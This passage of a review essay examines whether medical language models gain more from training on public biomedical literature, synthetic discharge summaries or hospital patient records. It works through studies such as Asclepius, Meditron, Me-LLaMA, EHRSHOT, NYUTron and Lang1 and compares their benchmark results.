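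Some current models still have strong expectations of this kind. In a test described in *Hearsay* (2026), researchers asked three models to diagnose a medical image without attaching one. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly refused, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always did. GPT-5.4 named diseases for every combination of scan type, age, race and sex, which was all the information it had. For MRI scans, 98% of the diagnoses it gave for older women were meningioma, a usually benign tumour, and 69% of those it gave for older men were glioma, a different brain tumour. Meningioma is more common in women, but most people who have a brain scan have no tumour.

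The bias can also reduce accuracy on rare diseases. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that a language model diagnosing 49 diseases on its own was much less accurate on the rarest third, and attributes this to how seldom medical text mentions them. That is plausible, though a doctor guided by actual disease rates would also miss rare diseases more often. In the proposed remedy, the language model handles the conversation and a separate program calculates the probabilities from a table linking symptoms to diseases. A hospital could supply that program with its own disease rates.

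A model could do well on ordinary diagnosis questions and still badly misjudge the risk in a general practice. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often they appear alongside the patient's symptoms in the text datasets Dolma and RedPajama, and finds that it can match a language model on such questions. Counts of mentions evidently contain a lot of medical information, but none of these studies compared a model's estimates with the rates in a clinic.

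### Timing, local practice and unpublished outcomes

Thousands of coded, time-stamped patient records show how long a ward usually waits before it repeats a test, which tests doctors order together, and what changes at weekends. Guidelines give the recommended timing, and some studies report average delays. A larger public corpus would add more recommendations and averages, but not the full sequences of events, which only patient records hold.

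This gap matters little for summarising a stay, because a model can take the times from the record the user supplies. It matters more for prediction, because a model can't identify a six-hour wait for a repeat test as a warning sign without information on how long that wait usually is.

Billing depends on both published rules and unpublished habits. The US government publishes its diagnosis codes and the guidelines for assigning them, and many insurers post their coverage policies. Even so, Jia and colleagues cite two studies in which language models had incomplete knowledge of the codes, and results on billing codes were among the weakest in MedHELM. More public text could close that gap, though a program that looks up the code would probably do it more easily. Published text can't show which of two defensible codes a hospital's staff prefer, which claims a local insurer rejects in practice,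 or local medical habits such as which antibiotic a ward tries first. A hospital can write some of this down, as Sheba and Cedars-Sinai plan to do with their protocols, and add it to the prompt without disclosing anything about a patient. Staff never write down the rest, and a model could only learn it from examples.

Journals have little reason to publish unremarkable cases. A man with heart failure who takes furosemide, loses two kilograms and goes home will appear in the literature only as part of a trial's average, if at all. His doctor may not have ordered a scan because nothing suggested he needed one. A model that has learned mostly from patients whose scans found something may recommend too many scans. Training on more journals wouldn't help, because their editors choose articles in much the same way. Patient forums contain more everyday illness, but the people who post there are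 not typical patients, and their posts don't include their medical records.

Some outcomes are missing from published text because researchers never wrote up a disappointing trial. Public trial registries hold some of these results, so a larger corpus that included them would help. National readmission rates are also public. But developers need individual patients' outcomes as labels for fine-tuning, and no amount of biomedical text can supply them. A hospital's own records are also incomplete, since patients may go to another hospital or die at home.

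### Patient stories in the literature

Supporters of public text can reply that journals do describe individual patients. In a case report, doctors describe one patient's illness, usually because it was rare or took an unexpected course. Zhao and colleagues (2023) extracted many of these accounts from PubMed Central to create PMC-Patients, a collection for testing programs that search for similar patients.

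Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, used the collection to train Asclepius, a language model for hospital notes. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the case reports as 158,000 synthetic discharge summaries. They told it to imitate real notes by using headings, unexplained abbreviations and minor grammatical errors, and not to add any clinical fact that was not in the report. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* gives "no evidence of evidence of fracture" as an example of an error in real notes. GPT-3.5 then wrote a question or instruction about each summary, along with an answer. The team continued pretraining LLaMA on the summaries and fine-tuned it on the answers. Generating the text cost about $1,000.

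Rewriting the case reports as synthetic summaries changed their style a great deal. The team measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text more easily. For a LLaMA model fine-tuned on MIMIC discharge summaries, perplexity was 71.7 on the original case reports and 4.8 on the synthetic summaries. On real summaries, it ranged from 2.2 for the hospital that supplied the training data to 5.2 for another hospital.

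For comparison, the team trained a second model, Asclepius-R, in the same way on 57,000 real MIMIC summaries. The table gives average grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, for the versions with 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 graded the first four rows, and four clinicians graded the last. The questions in the last two rows came from doctors who had been reading real discharge summaries.

| Test | Asclepius (synthetic notes) | Asclepius-R (real notes) | GPT-3.5 |
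|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 3.36 | 3.48 | 3.46 |
| MIMIC-IV | 3.34 | 3.45 | 3.34 |
| Notes from another hospital group | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Doctors' questions, graded by GPT-4 | 3.27 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| Doctors' questions, graded by clinicians | 3.03 | 3.15 | – |

The difference in the clinicians' grades could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but 100 questions are too few to establish that the models are equal. Asclepius-R, which was trained on real notes, scored the same as or higher than Asclepius on all seven of the team's test sets, at both model sizes, although it had learned from about a third as many notes. When the team cut the synthetic notes to the same number, Asclepius did slightly worse. Its disadvantage almost disappeared on notes from another hospital group, so some of the benefit of real notes was probably familiarity with one hospital. GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers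 for both models, which may have made the models more alike.

Kweon and colleagues do not claim that synthetic notes can completely replace real ones, but their result is good evidence that a model can learn to read discharge summaries without training on any. The privacy advantage is also real, since anyone can download Asclepius, while PhysioNet offers the other model, described in *Asclepius-R* (2024), only to researchers with approved access. But the tests had little to do with the other gaps. Each question was about a summary supplied to the model, so a model could answer well without having learned how common a disease is or how long a ward usually waits to repeat a test.

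Case reports do contain some ordinary care. Kweon and colleagues reproduce one about a 69-year-old woman whose brain swelled after doctors injected dye into her spine for a scan. It also mentions her diabetes and irregular heartbeat, and lists 11 regular medicines, including furosemide. Many hospital patients have a similar list, and a model could learn from such reports which drugs go with which conditions. But the report condenses her five days in hospital into two sentences. Most people who have this scan go home without trouble, and nobody writes case reports about them, so a model that learned about the scan only from case reports would greatly overestimate its danger. The 158,000 synthetic notes rewritten from case reports are just as unrepresentative, because the rewriting isn't allowed to add clinical facts.

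A developer might try to correct this by having a language model invent ordinary patients. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested this for depression with four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and compared 28,800 simulated patients with a US national health survey. The individual patients were believable, and 97.3% of those with raised scores satisfied the rule that depression must include low mood or loss of interest. But the simulated population did not match the survey. Two models shrank the survey's differences between Black and white people and between Hispanic and white people, and the other two flattened or reversed them. Adjusting the average for each group did not solve the problem, because the error for a combination of race, age and sex was not the sum of the errors for each.

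Synthetic data can stay closer to ordinary care if it starts from ordinary records. *ASCRIBE* (2026) describes a Thai system that drafts a doctor's note from a conversation with an outpatient. The team generated its training conversations from doctors' notes about real patients, and the resulting model was competitive without training on any real conversations. This approach keeps the original records out of the training set, but a hospital still has to supply them. The team warns that the synthetic conversations may not capture the variety of real ones, and simply mixing the two gave inconsistent improvements.

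## Whether further training on biomedical literature helps with real notes

Training a model on more biomedical articles might improve its reading of notes, even though articles leave out much of what patient records contain. From 2023 on, several groups continued pretraining open general models, mostly from Meta's Llama series, on medical literature. Researchers can measure what this additional training changed by giving each medical model and its base model, the general model it was built from, the same questions about the same notes.

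### How developers made the models

PMC-LLaMA was one of the first general models to be trained further on biomedical literature. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, report that its developers continued pretraining the original LLaMA on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. Meditron followed in late 2023, built on the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters (written 7B and 70B). Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, report that it was trained on 48 billion word pieces from guidelines, abstracts and papers. BioMistral's developers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, on articles from PubMed Central.

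The method is the next-word prediction of ordinary pretraining. For each word piece w_t in an article, the training program takes the probability P that the model gave it after the preceding text, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total

−Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Suppose an article states that furosemide lowers potassium. If the model gives "potassium" a probability of 0.2, the word adds 1.6 to the training loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1, so a model that already predicts an article well has little left to learn from it. The loss doesn't measure whether the model can still answer questions in the format a user requests.

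*DxDirector* describes a diagnostic system built on Llama 2 7B using a typical method. The developers trained the model further on 35,000 guideline articles, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers, mixing in general text so that it would keep its general knowledge.

Developers mostly reported results on multiple-choice questions. Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2024), in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, averaged the published gains over three common tests, including MedQA. Meditron gained 6.1 points over its base at 7B and 3.6 at 70B, and BioMistral gained 4.1. These figures deserve some suspicion. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, reviewed how developers had tested seven medical language models. Three developers had not compared their model with its base. None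 had checked whether a gain could be due to chance, and none had used questions about real clinical notes.

### Ten medical models against their bases

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models with the base models they were built from, using 22 sets of questions. Eight sets came from clinical notes. One of these was the MedNLI test described earlier. Four were about whether a note showed that the patient had asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity, two were about what an abbreviation meant in context, and one contained more varied questions about longer notes. The other 14 sets tested medical knowledge, mostly with exam questions.

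A language model's score can change a lot with the layout of the prompt, and the layout that works best for one model is rarely the best for another. For each model and dataset, the team therefore tried 11 layouts with 10 different sets of three solved examples, and kept the one of these 110 combinations that worked best on a separate set of questions. They then compared the two models on the test questions. To account for chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of those differences was entirely above or entirely below zero.

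| Questions | How the models were used | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
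| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The worst result, a loss in 56.7% of comparisons on notes when prompts included three solved examples, is based on only 30 comparisons. These cover only MedNLI and the two abbreviation tests, because the notes in the other five note datasets were too long to fit into most models' prompts alongside the examples. The zero-shot results, from prompts without examples, cover all eight datasets and are less lopsided.

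The results changed when both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the training questions for a task. The medical models then never lost on knowledge questions, but their average gain was only 1.6 points. On notes, nine in ten comparisons were ties, and both models usually did well. A hospital with labelled notes would therefore have gained almost nothing by starting from the medical model. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA for nearly all of this fine-tuning and tested only questions with a fixed set of answers, so the result might not hold for full fine-tuning or for writing tasks.

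### How one prompt can create a benefit

The earlier claims could have arisen because different models can do best with different prompt layouts. On one test, Clinical Camel, a medical model based on Llama 2 70B, did best with the word "Question" between pairs of asterisks and an equals sign after it. With the same instructions and questions, Llama 2 did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it.

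Jeong and colleagues compared Clinical Camel with Llama 2 on 11 knowledge datasets. When both models used the prompt layout and examples chosen for Clinical Camel, it won on six datasets and lost on none. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on four. The team then tuned prompts only for the medical models and counted every difference in accuracy, however small. The medical models' overall zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on notes. So developers who tune a prompt for their new model and reuse it for the old one can report a large benefit in good faith.

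### Articles, examination questions and conversations

Four of the ten models were trained mainly on articles and guidelines: the two Meditron models, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM. Clinical Camel was trained on PubMed articles, but also on chatbot conversations and examination questions. The three Med42 models were trained largely on examination questions, flashcards and general instructions. OpenBioLLM's developers did not disclose the training data for its two models.

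In zero-shot use on notes, the four literature models did worse than the other six. They won 2 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 19, while the other six won 19, tied 21 and lost 8. BioMedGPT-LM accounts for eight of the 19 losses because it often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, but the other three literature models also lost far more often than they won. With three examples in the prompt, the four literature models won 3 of 12 comparisons and lost 7, about the same proportions as all ten models together.

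The other six models' 19 wins are weaker evidence for biomedical training than they look. Clinical Camel and the first Med42 model supplied 13 of them, and both started from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Jeong and colleagues note that part of their advantage may have come from learning to answer questions in the expected form. Clinical Camel won on seven of the eight note datasets when neither model saw examples, but on none of the three where both saw examples first.

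### Tests with longer tasks

Dada and colleagues compared 12 biomedical models with the base models they were built from on six tasks, some of which required the model to write. The three short tasks were MedNLI, listing a patient's problems from part of a note, and summarizing a health question from a member of the public. The three long tasks were answering questions about long records, explaining discharge summaries to patients, and assigning diagnosis codes to those summaries. Only four of the six tasks use real notes, because the public's questions are not clinical text and the long records describe 20 fictional patients.

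According to the paper's abstract, 11 of the 12 models declined, meaning that each did worse than its base model on at least one task. Four did worse on all six tasks, and one, a variant of BioMistral, did better on all six. The table compares the gains that developers reported on examinations with the changes that Dada and colleagues measured, all in points.

| Medical model | Base model | Examinations, as reported | Short tasks | Long tasks |
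|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 | +6.1 | −7.1 | – |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 | +3.6 | −4.6 | – |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 | −0.6 | −15.2 | −13.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-8B | Llama 3 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Med42-70B | Llama 3 | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |

Gains on examinations did not reliably predict gains on the other tasks, much as *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* had found with PubMedGPT. The errors suggest that several models had become generally less reliable. Meditron-7B scored 2.4 on MedNLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33, so its answers can hardly have been in a usable form. Med42-70B scored 79 points below its base model on the part of the long-record task that tests whether a model reports that the answer is missing from the record.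 When asked for diagnosis codes, some models listed consecutive numbers and others kept repeating the same words.

Using a newer general model helped more on these tasks than further training on biomedical literature. On the long records, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 30.0 and BioMistral, which was built on it, scored 26.7. The next version of Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 57.4.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner et al., 2025) similarly found that biomedical models generally did worse than general ones and invented more facts. The study used case challenges published in *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as well as clinical tasks such as summarising and coding. The performance gap seemed to depend on model size. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% on the *JAMA* cases, compared with 65% for its general counterpart, while OpenBioLLM-8B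 scored 30% on the *New England Journal* cases, compared with 64.3% for its counterpart.

Those two pairs of scores come from different journals, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Dada and colleagues report the opposite, that larger models tend to lose more from medical training, but their results are mixed. OpenBioLLM lost more at 8B and Med42 lost more at 70B, so how each developer trained the model probably matters more than its size.

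The two studies are also not independent. Amin Dada and Jens Kleesiek, of the university hospital in Essen, co-wrote both, and Dorfner and colleagues took many of their clinical tasks from the benchmark that Dada's team had assembled. The only separate test uses journal cases, which are edited accounts rather than notes. Jeong and colleagues are a different team and used a different method, so their agreement is more valuable, though they too used MedNLI and several of the same models.

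### Repeated material and forgotten skills

The base models had probably learned from much of this literature already. Jeong and colleagues point out that public collections often used for pretraining, such as the Pile, include PubMed text. Nobody outside the companies that built the base models can measure the overlap.

Experiments with older models fit this explanation. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that continued pretraining helps most when the new text is very different from the model's earlier training text. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) describes further training on text generated from UMLS, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. BERT improved on five of six biomedical tasks, but BioBERT, which had already been trained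 on PubMed, did not improve consistently and lost 5.2 points on one set of questions.

If overlap is the reason, medical text should help more in a language that the base model handles less well. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) in effect tested this in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They selected 7.3 million German medical documents from web text and continued the pretraining of three general models on them. Average accuracy on German medical questions rose from 49.7% to 56.3% for Mistral 7B and from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. A 24B Mistral model, which started with a higher score, improved only from 71.9% to 73.5%. More public text can therefore still add medical knowledge, at least to small models outside English. The team did not test any of the models on clinical notes.

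Overlap would explain equal scores, but the medical models often scored lower. Forgetting is a likely cause. Continued pretraining changes the same parameters that store a model's earlier skills, and articles give the model little practice in following instructions. Doll and colleagues found that their models had lost some of that ability. They partly restored it by merging, or blending the new model's parameters with those of its base, but the merged models sometimes mixed languages and wrote at greater length. The BioMistral variant that improved on all six of Dada's tasks was also merged.

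Jeong and colleagues also found that when they allowed the models to output only one of the answer letters, the medical models' share of losses on notes fell from 56.7% to 43.3% with three examples in the prompt. Without examples, under the same restriction, the medical models won slightly more often than they lost, 34.7% against 28.0%. Some of the original losses must therefore have come from badly formed answers. After fine-tuning, nearly all the comparisons were ties, which also suggests that the models could quickly relearn whatever they had forgotten about answering such questions.

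Forgetting could also explain a poor result on a task that doesn't involve notes. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general counterparts at checking whether research articles describe clinical trials properly, even though such articles closely resemble the text that biomedical models learn from. However, *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of research papers, found mostly no significant difference between medical models and the models they were built from, and MedGemma scored about the same as the general Gemma 3.

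Developers try to limit forgetting by mixing general text into the training data, but the right amount is unclear. Xie and colleagues conclude that general text plays a vital role in preventing forgetting. They report that PMC-LLaMA, whose training data was one part in 20 general text and the rest medical, lost about 2.7% on both general and medical tasks. But Meditron, with only one part in 100 general text, lost 1%, on general tasks alone, so the proportion can't be the whole explanation.

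These experiments measure the value of training on more biomedical literature, because nearly every base model had probably learned from some of it already. For notes in English, that added value has been close to zero and sometimes negative. To measure the value of the literature as a whole, a developer would have to pretrain two models from scratch, one with medical articles and one without. Medical language learned from public text is clearly useful for some work with records, as tEHR showed when it replaced codes with their descriptions.

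### Mixing literature with notes

Me-LLaMA is the main evidence that further training helps, but its training data included clinical notes as well as literature. Xie and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on 129 billion word pieces of biomedical literature, clinical notes and general text, in a ratio of 15:1:4. All the notes came from MIMIC collections. The team then fine-tuned the model separately for each task and compared it with Llama 2 and Meditron. The table gives the 70B models' scores, out of 100, on four tasks that use clinical text.

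| Task | Llama 2 | Meditron (literature) | Me-LLaMA (literature and notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI (F1) | 88.4 | 89.7 | 91.6 |
| Summarising chest X-ray reports (overlap with a reference summary) | 44.0 | 45.8 | 47.6 |
| Marking medical terms in notes (F1) | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Answering questions about records (F1) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

Me-LLaMA scored highest on the first two tasks, a few points above Llama 2, and Meditron fell about halfway between them. These scores could mean that training on literature produced part of the gain and training on notes produced more, but the evidence for either effect is weak. Jeong and colleagues found no significant difference between Meditron-70B and Llama 2 on any note dataset after fine-tuning, including MedNLI, so Meditron's 1.3-point lead on that dataset may be due to chance. Me-LLaMA also trained on more than twice as much text as Meditron,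 with a larger share of general text, and either difference could account for some of its lead.

The source of the notes matters as well. MedNLI and the X-ray reports come from the same Boston hospital as Me-LLaMA's training notes, and the pretraining data included the collection of X-ray reports that the test was drawn from. On the other two tasks, whose notes come from different collections, Me-LLaMA had no advantage.

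Most of Me-LLaMA's improvement in zero-shot use came from instruction tuning rather than continued pretraining. After continued pretraining, the 70B model scored 25.6 on MedNLI, slightly below Llama 2's 26.5. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 215,000 instructions with answers, of which 30,000 drew on MIMIC records, and its score rose to 67.5. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for general conversation scored 51.5. Each pass through the pretraining data took about 700 hours on 160 graphics processors, while a pass through the instructions took about 70 hours on eight, or one two-hundredth of the computing time. Xie and colleagues advise developers with limited resources to prioritize instruction tuning.

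A newer general model can also outperform a medical one. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four models fine-tuned to identify from discharge summaries whether one event came before, after or during another. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from 2024, did best, with an F1 of 89.2. It beat the larger Me-LLaMA-13B and two versions of GatorTron, which had been trained mostly on clinical notes. Me-LLaMA was at a disadvantage because its base model was older, so the result doesn't show that its training on notes didn't help. Llama still needed patient data for fine-tuning. The study used only 190 discharge summaries for training and validation, but people had labelled 33,543 relations in them.

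## Whether training on records improves predictions about patients

Training on records ought to matter more for predicting what will happen to a patient than for reading a note. A note about a man with heart failure might contain his potassium result, which a model only has to find, but it won't contain whether he will be back in hospital within a month. The hospital's records show how often similar patients came back, and a model could learn this in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both. Several studies compare models that differ at both stages, which makes their results easy to misread.

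Pretraining on records is most likely to help at the hospital that supplied them. Researchers have tested whether it helps there, using coded records at Stanford and notes at New York University (NYU).

### From a list to a probability

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general model could replace a model trained on patient records on EHRSHOT, a benchmark from Wornow, Fries, Shah and colleagues at Stanford. EHRSHOT has the coded records of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 yes-or-no questions about them. Three questions are about hospital operations: transfer to intensive care, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days. Six are about new diagnoses within a year, five about abnormal laboratory results, and one about chest X-rays.

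A program first writes out the patient's codes as a list, with the most recent visit at the top. For the man with heart failure, part of it might look like this (an invented example):

> Patient age: 72, male
>
> Inpatient visit (current): furosemide, intravenous; potassium 3.9, 3.2
>
> Emergency visit (140 days before prediction): congestive heart failure; chest X-ray

Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general model that outputs embeddings instead of text, then turns the list into an embedding, z. In the last step, logistic regression converts the embedding into a probability:

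p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in z, and w·z is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. If w·z + b is 0, the predicted risk is 50%, and if it is −2, the predicted risk is 12%. A fitting program sets w and b using patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, without changing the general model.

Hegselmann and colleagues call this approach data-independent, but only the embedding is. The predictor that uses it is trained on labelled data from Stanford patients. When a general model answered the questions directly, with no fitted predictor, its AUROC averaged only 0.611.

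The Stanford record model, CLMBR-T-Base, takes codes as input instead of a written list. It learned by predicting the next code in the histories of 2.57 million patients from the same population as the test patients. Its embedding also goes into a logistic regression fitted on labelled patients.

A third method uses no pretraining. It counts how often each code appears in periods such as the last 90 days and the 90 days before that. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it.

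### A tie at Stanford

| Method | Patient records in pretraining | Labelled patients | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | None known | Yes | 0.769 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | 2.57 million patients | Yes | 0.769 |
| Both embeddings together | 2.57 million patients | Yes | 0.788 |
| Counts of codes | None | Yes | 0.777 |
| General model answering directly | None known | No | 0.611 |

Pretraining on the records of 2.57 million patients gave no higher average score than pretraining on public text, and both scored slightly lower than counting. The gap was 0.008, which means that counting would put about eight more of every 1,000 random pairs of patients in the right order. A hospital with enough labels would have gained nothing on average by replacing its counts with either embedding alone.

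The combined score is better evidence for training on records. Adding the embedding from CLMBR-T-Base, the record model, to Qwen's raised the average by 0.019, so CLMBR-T-Base had evidently learned something from patient records that Qwen had not learned from text. tEHR, which further trains a general model on coded histories, also gained from using both text and records. CLMBR-T-Base was also ahead on the three operational questions, by 0.824 to 0.797, so it must have trailed on some of the others.

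Hegselmann and colleagues report that the general model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, took 21 hours, 48 minutes and 56 seconds to run, more than 200 times as long as CLMBR-T-Base, which took 6 minutes and 4 seconds. The difference would matter to a hospital that wants to update every inpatient's risk each night.

CLMBR-T-Base, the record model, is much smaller than Qwen3-Embedding-8B and dates from 2023. A larger record model trained on the same histories might have outperformed Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so the tie doesn't mean that web text and patient records are equally informative.

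### When labels are scarce

Qwen3-Embedding-8B has to compress a long list of codes in one step, which may leave much of its medical knowledge unused. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (Demirel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added a step before the embedding. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read the list and wrote a short summary for the question at hand, with headings such as main risk factors, protective factors and what remained unknown. Qwen then embedded the summary instead of the list.

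One of their examples is a 72-year-old woman whose sodium has fallen from 138 to 131 in 24 days. According to the summary, she started a thiazide, a common water tablet, 12 days before the prediction, and these drugs lower sodium most in the first week or two. The timing of this effect is in the literature, but a record model would have to learn it from many patients who took the drug and had their sodium measured afterwards.

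In a second version, GPT-5 mini read 40 varied patient records and designed a standard form listing what to extract for each question. The table shows average AUROC over the 15 EHRSHOT questions for both versions and for the record model.

| Method | 20 labelled patients | All labelled patients |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Standard form | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | about 0.60 | 0.725 |

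With 20 labelled patients, ten with the outcome and ten without, the plain list and the counts also scored about 0.60. The summaries' lead over the record model halved as the number of labels grew. When Demirel and colleagues removed the interpretive remarks from the summaries, leaving only the facts, performance fell noticeably with few labels but hardly at all with the full set. General medical knowledge seems to make up for missing labels, and to matter less once a hospital has them.

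To limit the cost, the team used only part of the data for some questions, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Hegselmann and colleagues. The weaker methods also ranked differently. With all the labels in this reduced set, CLMBR-T-Base beat both the plain list and the counts. Pretraining on records may therefore help more when there are fewer labels. David Sontag of MIT co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

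The standard form can also avoid the slow running time. A language model can write a script that fills in the form, so the hospital doesn't have to run a language model on each patient. The hospital can then feed the completed forms to boosted trees, much as it would with counts. However, the records in EHRSHOT are all coded, and doctors' notes contain information that the codes leave out.

### NYUTron and its alarms

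*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a BERT-type model pretrained on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients of NYU Langone Health. The team fine-tuned it separately to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer would at first refuse to pay. On notes written later than the training notes, its AUROC ranged from 0.787 for length of stay to 0.949 for death in hospital.

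On the four tasks where the team had a conventional model for comparison, NYUTron led by between 0.054 (readmission) and 0.147 (insurance denial). The conventional models were fairly weak baselines, though. The one for readmission used only the length of the stay, whether it began as an emergency, a score for chronic illness, and the number of recent emergency visits. By contrast, the counting method at Stanford uses every code. NYUTron's lead shows that notes contain more than those four facts, but it doesn't show that pretraining on notes was responsible.

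Comparing BERT-type models that differ in pretraining better isolates the effect of training on records. After fine-tuning on all the labelled notes, the models pretrained on general and biomedical text had AUROCs 0.024 to 0.032 lower than NYUTron's for predicting readmission. A model with no pretraining needed about 100,000 labelled notes to reach an AUROC of 0.75, which NYUTron reached with about 10,000. As at Stanford, the main benefit was needing fewer labels.

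A model pretrained partly on notes from the University of Florida, rather than NYU's own, did worse than NYUTron when fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled examples but about as well when fine-tuned on the full set (0.801 against 0.799). The team concluded that good fine-tuning data matter more than pretraining, and advised hospitals short of computing power to fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained. This is close to the middle view, except that the team would prefer that model to have been pretrained on clinical text.

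NYU then ran NYUTron on live discharge notes from January to April 2022, without letting it affect care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a readmission within 30 days. The model predicted 82% of these readmissions, with an AUROC of 0.787. It flagged about 13,000 discharges in all, or about 45%, and about four in five of those were not followed by a readmission within 30 days. Six doctors reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had correctly predicted and judged 27 preventable.

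### Lang1 against larger general models

In November 2025 Jiang and colleagues introduced NYUTron's successor, Lang1, a family of models that generate text, as chatbots do. They pretrained it from scratch on 80 billion word pieces from NYU notes and 627 billion from the web. The notes cover 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023. The team built a test, ReMedE, from 668,331 NYU notes. It has the same five tasks as before, and the test notes date from 2024, after all the pretraining data.

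Without fine-tuning, the general and biomedical models did badly on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs between 0.366, which is worse than chance, and 0.717. Death was the exception. After fine-tuning, the version of Lang1 with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 0.036 to 0.068. A revised version of the paper, from March 2026, gives these results across the five tasks:

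| Model | How the team used it | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | Fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fine-tuned | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | Zero-shot | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

Pretraining on NYU notes was not enough for Lang1 to make these predictions. Jiang and colleagues tested it repeatedly during pretraining. Its reading comprehension scores rose, but its zero-shot predictions stayed close to chance, even though its training data included about 180 million notes from the hospital whose patients it was tested on. Training it to follow general instructions didn't help either, and it could make the predictions only after training on notes labelled with outcomes.

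Pretraining improved the results from those labels. Even with 362,259 labelled discharge notes, the pretrained model scored 0.047 higher on readmission than one of the same design without pretraining. Lang1-1B also outperformed a version of Llama 3.2 1B with further training on biomedical text at every number of labels tested. The gap was widest, at 0.179, with 100 labelled notes. For small models used at the hospital that supplied the notes, this is strong evidence that publications can't replace clinical text in pretraining.

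The 0.128 gap in mean AUROC between Lang1-1B and the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B is harder to interpret. Llama's best score on any task was 0.788, so it trailed Lang1 by at least 0.171 on predicting death. In 2023, boosted trees given about a dozen measurements had reached roughly 0.875 on that task, although on patients from an earlier year. A language model fine-tuned on NYU's admission notes should do at least as well, so Llama's lower score suggests that its fine-tuning worked poorly. Some of Lang1's lead may therefore have little to do with its training on records.

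The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is complicated because the team had the resources for only LoRA on that model, but adjusted all of Lang1's parameters. The team also cut every note to 512 word pieces for fine-tuning, which removes one advantage of larger models, their ability to use long documents. Giving models the whole note made no significant difference in zero-shot use, but that check didn't cover the fine-tuned models. The general models in the table came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the study doesn't show how current ones would do.

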